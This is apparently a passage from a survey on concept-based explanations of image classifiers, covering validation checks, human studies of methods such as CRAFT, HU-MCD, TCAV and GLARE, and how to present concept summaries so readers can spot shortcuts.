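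A long list of candidate concepts makes it harder to identify the ones that matter. Piratla and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case with one relevant concept, the chance that an ordinary regression ranks it first falls exponentially as irrelevant concepts are added. Their estimator shrinks the importance of any concept that the network's activations represent noisily. For example, if a concept's direction has length 1 and its noise term is 4, the estimator divides its importance by 1 + 4 = 5. In the idealised case, the estimator gives only the relevant concept a score above zero.

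### Checks to report beside a summary

1. **Errors on all classes.** Give the logit error and the probability error on images that played no part in learning the concepts, along with the top-class agreement. State which surrogate produced them.
2. **The remainder.** Report how much of the logit the concepts leave unexplained, and how often the prediction would change without that part. Do this separately for images the network gets wrong.
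3. **Random comparisons.** Repeat the scores with random importances and with random directions. For an SAE, include a version with frozen random parts.
4. **Repeated runs.** Change the random seed and the sample of images several times. Show the range of each concept's importance and mark the concepts that don't reappear.
5. **A planted cue.** Train copies of the network with an artificial shortcut of varying strength. Report whether the method finds the cue and whether its importance rises as the reliance grows.
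6. **Details of any deletion test.** Say what replaced the deleted concept and whether the altered activations stay within the range of real ones.

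## What people learn from concept summaries

A summary can pass all of these checks and still be of little use to its reader. A useful summary lets the reader predict what the classifier will do with a new image, notice when it relies on something irrelevant, and decide what to correct. Many studies instead test whether people find an explanation clear or recognise a concept when they see it again. These are easier to measure, but good results don't show that anyone has understood the classifier.

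### Predicting the classifier

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT on an existing benchmark in which participants study images with the classifier's predictions and an explanation, then predict its output on new images. A baseline group studies the same material without explanations. The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, participants look for a bias the classifier has when it distinguishes huskies from wolves. The second uses leaves that untrained people struggle to tell apart. The third uses kit foxes and red foxes, where the classifier's mistakes are hard to understand.

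The table shows the participants' accuracy, averaged over three sessions. The heatmap row shows the result for the best of six methods on each task, which slightly favours heatmaps.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Best heatmap method | 82.5% | 85.0% | 60.0% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
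| CRAFT, concepts and their locations | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

The "concepts only" row is the closest to a concept-level summary, because those participants saw the concepts for the class but no heatmaps showing where each one appeared. On huskies and wolves, seeing the concepts raised their accuracy by 23 percentage points, and adding the locations raised it by another 10. On the leaves, concepts helped about as much as a good heatmap.

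None of the explanations helped participants on the fox task, the one that most resembles debugging a confusing error. Participants who saw CRAFT's concepts did worse than those who saw no explanation, and not much better than guessing. This may be because the two foxes, like the malamute and the husky, share most of their concepts, so a list of each class's concepts leaves out what separates them.

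### Recognising a concept

Fel and colleagues also tested whether CRAFT's concepts are coherent. Participants tried to pick the odd one out of five image crops, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The 36 machine-learning experts were right 70% of the time and the 37 laypeople 61%. Splitting concepts into sub-concepts raised these figures to 75% and 67%, but only the laypeople's gain was statistically significant.

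Grobrügge and colleagues ran a similar study of HU-MCD. They showed 41 people an image with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts from the same class the region belonged to. Each concept appeared as a group of example images. Participants also marked which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words.

| Method | Correct matches | Concepts recognised | Recognised and described differently from the others |
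|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70% | 67% | 61% |
| ACE | 43% | 46% | 38% |
| MCD | 31% | 50% | 38% |

MCD's concepts were often recognisable one at a time but too similar to tell apart. HU-MCD did much better, probably because it cuts images along the outlines of objects and parts. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 20%, which raises all the scores a little.

Participants never had to predict the network's output, so the study measures how distinct the concepts look. As in the neuron test described earlier, people can also succeed by ruling out wrong answers. Colin and colleagues found that this can change which network seems more interpretable. In the neuron test, people scored 83% on a ResNet50 and 80% on a vision transformer, but the transformer scored higher after the researchers subtracted people's scores with almost uninformative examples.

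### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues asked how many concepts a person can handle. They recruited 125 online workers, most with little knowledge of machine learning, and tested explanations in which each concept adds to or subtracts from a class's score. For every image, participants ticked the concepts they saw and then guessed which of four classes the model had predicted. One group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

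| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts found, of those present | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, accuracy was how often the concepts people ticked gave the model's class the highest score. The study included only images for which correct ticks would have done this, so every error came from people missing concepts or ticking absent ones. Concept summaries had a small advantage over example images, and individual scores varied widely.

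Participants also chose between explanations of different lengths, knowing that longer ones matched the model more often. Of them, 28% preferred 8 concepts, 33% preferred 16, 21% preferred 32 and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32 concepts.

That number is less firm than it sounds because it rests on time, missed concepts and preference. Accuracy barely changed between 8 and 32 concepts, and nobody had to work with 64. The researchers also acknowledge that a developer looking for a fault may tolerate a longer list than an online worker. Still, going from 8 concepts to 32 nearly tripled the time without improving accuracy, which is a good reason to keep lists short.

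A full summary far exceeds any such limit. The ResNet18 scene classifier has 407 named detectors and 365 classes, so its class-by-concept table has almost 150,000 entries. Most of the SAEs in Colin and colleagues' study have 7,680 features. Chiaburu and colleagues restricted their human test to two features because these took participants 25 minutes on average. At that pace, 407 detectors would take about 85 hours. Ordinary reading would be quicker, since their task included scoring 160 image patches per feature, but nobody will read the whole table carefully.

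### Ways of shortening a summary

Concept summaries usually show only the top few concepts for each class. This suits a reader who wants the main idea, but a list ranked by average contribution leaves out rare concepts, such as an occasional watermark. The summary therefore needs a second list that ranks each concept by its contribution in images where it is present.

Grouping detectors that share a name, such as the several kinds of *grass*, shortens the list without discarding any of them. This works only if the detectors affect the class in similar ways. If one grass detector raises the class score and another lowers it, they should be listed separately.

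A reader can also start from a suspicious concept instead of a class. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) first finds an artifact that a model has learned, then retrieves the other classes it affects. This is probably the most efficient way to look for shortcuts in a large table, because the reader only has to judge a concept such as a watermark once for all classes.

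Contrasts between two classes leave out any concept that supports both equally. They are suited to explaining why the classifier confuses two particular classes, and the fox task would be a good test of whether they help people. But 365 classes make 66,430 possible pairs, so the reader needs to have a particular confusion in mind first.

The most flexible option is to let people ask questions. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) stores the explanations of individual images in a database and uses a language model to turn a question into a database query. It returns a short text answer with statistics and supporting images. When asked what appears with sculptures in living rooms, it listed walls (12 images, or 80%) and sofas (9 images, or 60%), among other things.

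The system returned the right result for 95.2% of 500 test questions built from the same 24 templates as its training data, but for 35% of 300 questions with unfamiliar wording or structure. It answered 12% of the informally worded questions correctly and none of those with double negatives. Yet 99.3% of the queries for these unfamiliar questions ran without an error, because the model tends to fall back on the nearest template from its training data. Most wrong answers therefore look just like right ones to the reader, though Vasu and Mangannavar call this behaviour graceful degradation. Showing a plain restatement of the query beside each answer would make such errors easier to catch.

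The evaluation checked the answers against a reference database and involved no users, so it didn't test whether people would think to ask the right questions. Someone who suspects that a classifier recognises wolves by snow can ask about snow, but nobody will ask about a hospital tag they haven't noticed.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained classifiers on images in which a spurious signal (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) accompanied one class. They counted a classifier as defective if adding the signal to other images changed its prediction to that class for more than 85% of them.

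In the human study, 200 people judged dog-breed classifiers, some sound and some defective. They rated how likely they were to recommend each one for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). In half of the conditions, participants were warned about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Defective, no warning | Defective, warning |
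|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the defective classifiers. Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, lowering ratings from 4 to 3, but the training images had the same effect on ratings of sound classifiers. With a warning, only TCAV brought the median rating below the middle of the scale.

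A separate test on hand X-rays helps explain the result. When the researchers scored only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, TCAV's results for a classifier that relied on a hospital tag were statistically indistinguishable from those for a sound one, so the scores did not reveal that a concept was missing from the list. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it.

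The rating is an imperfect measure of what people noticed. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports pilot studies in which participants considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

#### Do discovered concepts solve the problem?

TCAV can test only the concepts an analyst chooses, so Adebayo and colleagues' result may not extend to methods that discover concepts. They call such methods promising, but when they checked ACE, its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and didn't work for stripes or blur. Methods that learn from patch embeddings don't need segments, and one found the watermark in the chess experiment, though under much easier conditions than a real audit.

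*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a measure that works across different types of explanation. Even if an explanation contains evidence of a spurious correlation, a person still has to notice it and interpret it correctly.

Sixt and colleagues tested that step with discovered concepts. They generated pictures of two abstract animals that differ in the position of their legs, and biased the data so that the classifier also used the animals' colour and, to a lesser extent, the shape of their blocks. Background and posture had no consistent effect. Participants judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the classifier. One group saw concepts from a matrix factorization adapted from ICE. Another saw counterfactuals, which are images altered to change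 the classifier's output. The baseline group saw only a grid of 50 images sorted by the classifier's score. The table gives the share of correct answers from 192 participants.

| Attribute | Relevant? | Concepts | Sorted grid | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Yes | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| Colour | Yes | 32% | 59% | 82% |
| Shape | Yes | 32% | 93% | 90% |
| Background | No | 19% | 96% | 79% |
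| Posture | No | 32% | 70% | 71% |
| All | | 32% | 81% | 85% |

Participants did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so the concepts misled them. About four in five thought the background mattered, and two in three thought the colour didn't. Their written answers suggest that ambiguous highlighting was one reason. Each concept appeared as a highlighted region, often the whole animal, which could indicate the animal's colour, shape or pose. Many participants also expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely in every image.

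The test put concept summaries at a disadvantage. The five concepts that participants saw correlated only weakly with the classifier's output (0.21 to 0.34), and the factorization had no sign constraints because the network's activations included negative values. A colour bias is also much harder to recognise than a watermark in one corner would be. However, participants had a list of the five attributes to consider, which someone auditing a real classifier wouldn't have.

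People may also see a shortcut and not mind it. *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) showed 59 people a simulated AI's decisions about whether trespassers near railway tracks were in danger, each with five concept images. If all five images repeated the background of the original picture, this implied that the AI used the background. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity could be a bad sign.

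On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's performance at 55.0 when the background repeated and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that wasn't significant. Only five people clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred repeated ones. When the person's distance from the tracks varied, which does matter for danger, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. Müller's earlier study, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), also found that people didn't distinguish useful generalisations from wrong representations. Participants in the newer study were not railway or AI experts, and they may have been rating how relevant each feature is to danger instead of how the AI used it. Still, seeing a row of similar pictures evidently isn't enough to make most people suspicious.

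#### Acting on a concept list

The results are better when people know that their task is to remove unwanted concepts. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, users look at each concept's image patches or description and mark it as wanted or unwanted before retraining. Accuracy on the worst group rose by up to 26% over the original model. The datasets had known shortcuts, so the result shows that people's judgements can be useful once the shortcut appears among the concepts in a recognisable form.

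### What to show beside a concept's name

A concept name such as *bird feeder* should come with example images that have the relevant region marked. The examples should include weak and typical cases as well as the strongest ones, since the strongest may all show one kind of feeder. If a region could represent a colour, a shape or an object, pairs of images that differ in only one of these will show which one it represents.

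Counterexamples should include feeders that the detector misses and other objects that it mistakes for feeders. For a suspected shortcut, the most informative picture is of a feeder with no bird, shown with the classifier's answer. If that answer is *hummingbird*, the reader can see the problem directly rather than infer it from a repeated background.

The reader also needs to know how large a concept's effect is in the images that contain it, and what share of images those are. Seeing that a feeder appears in only some hummingbird pictures teaches the reader that a relevant concept need not appear every time. In Sixt and colleagues' study, most participants who expected it to appear every time missed the colour bias. The summary should also show whether the concept raises or lowers the class's score and, if the model often confuses that class with another, how the concept affects the other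 class's score.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents features in a table whose layout could be adapted to images. For each feature, the table shows the activation rate, a histogram of activations, the model's probabilities for the top classes, the example that activates it most and an error rate. Users can rank and filter the features. Sorting by error rate would bring up concepts that accompany mistakes, including ones nobody had suspected.

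A grid of ordinary images sorted by class score should accompany the summary. It needs no concept method, and in Sixt and colleagues' study it helped people far more than the concepts did.
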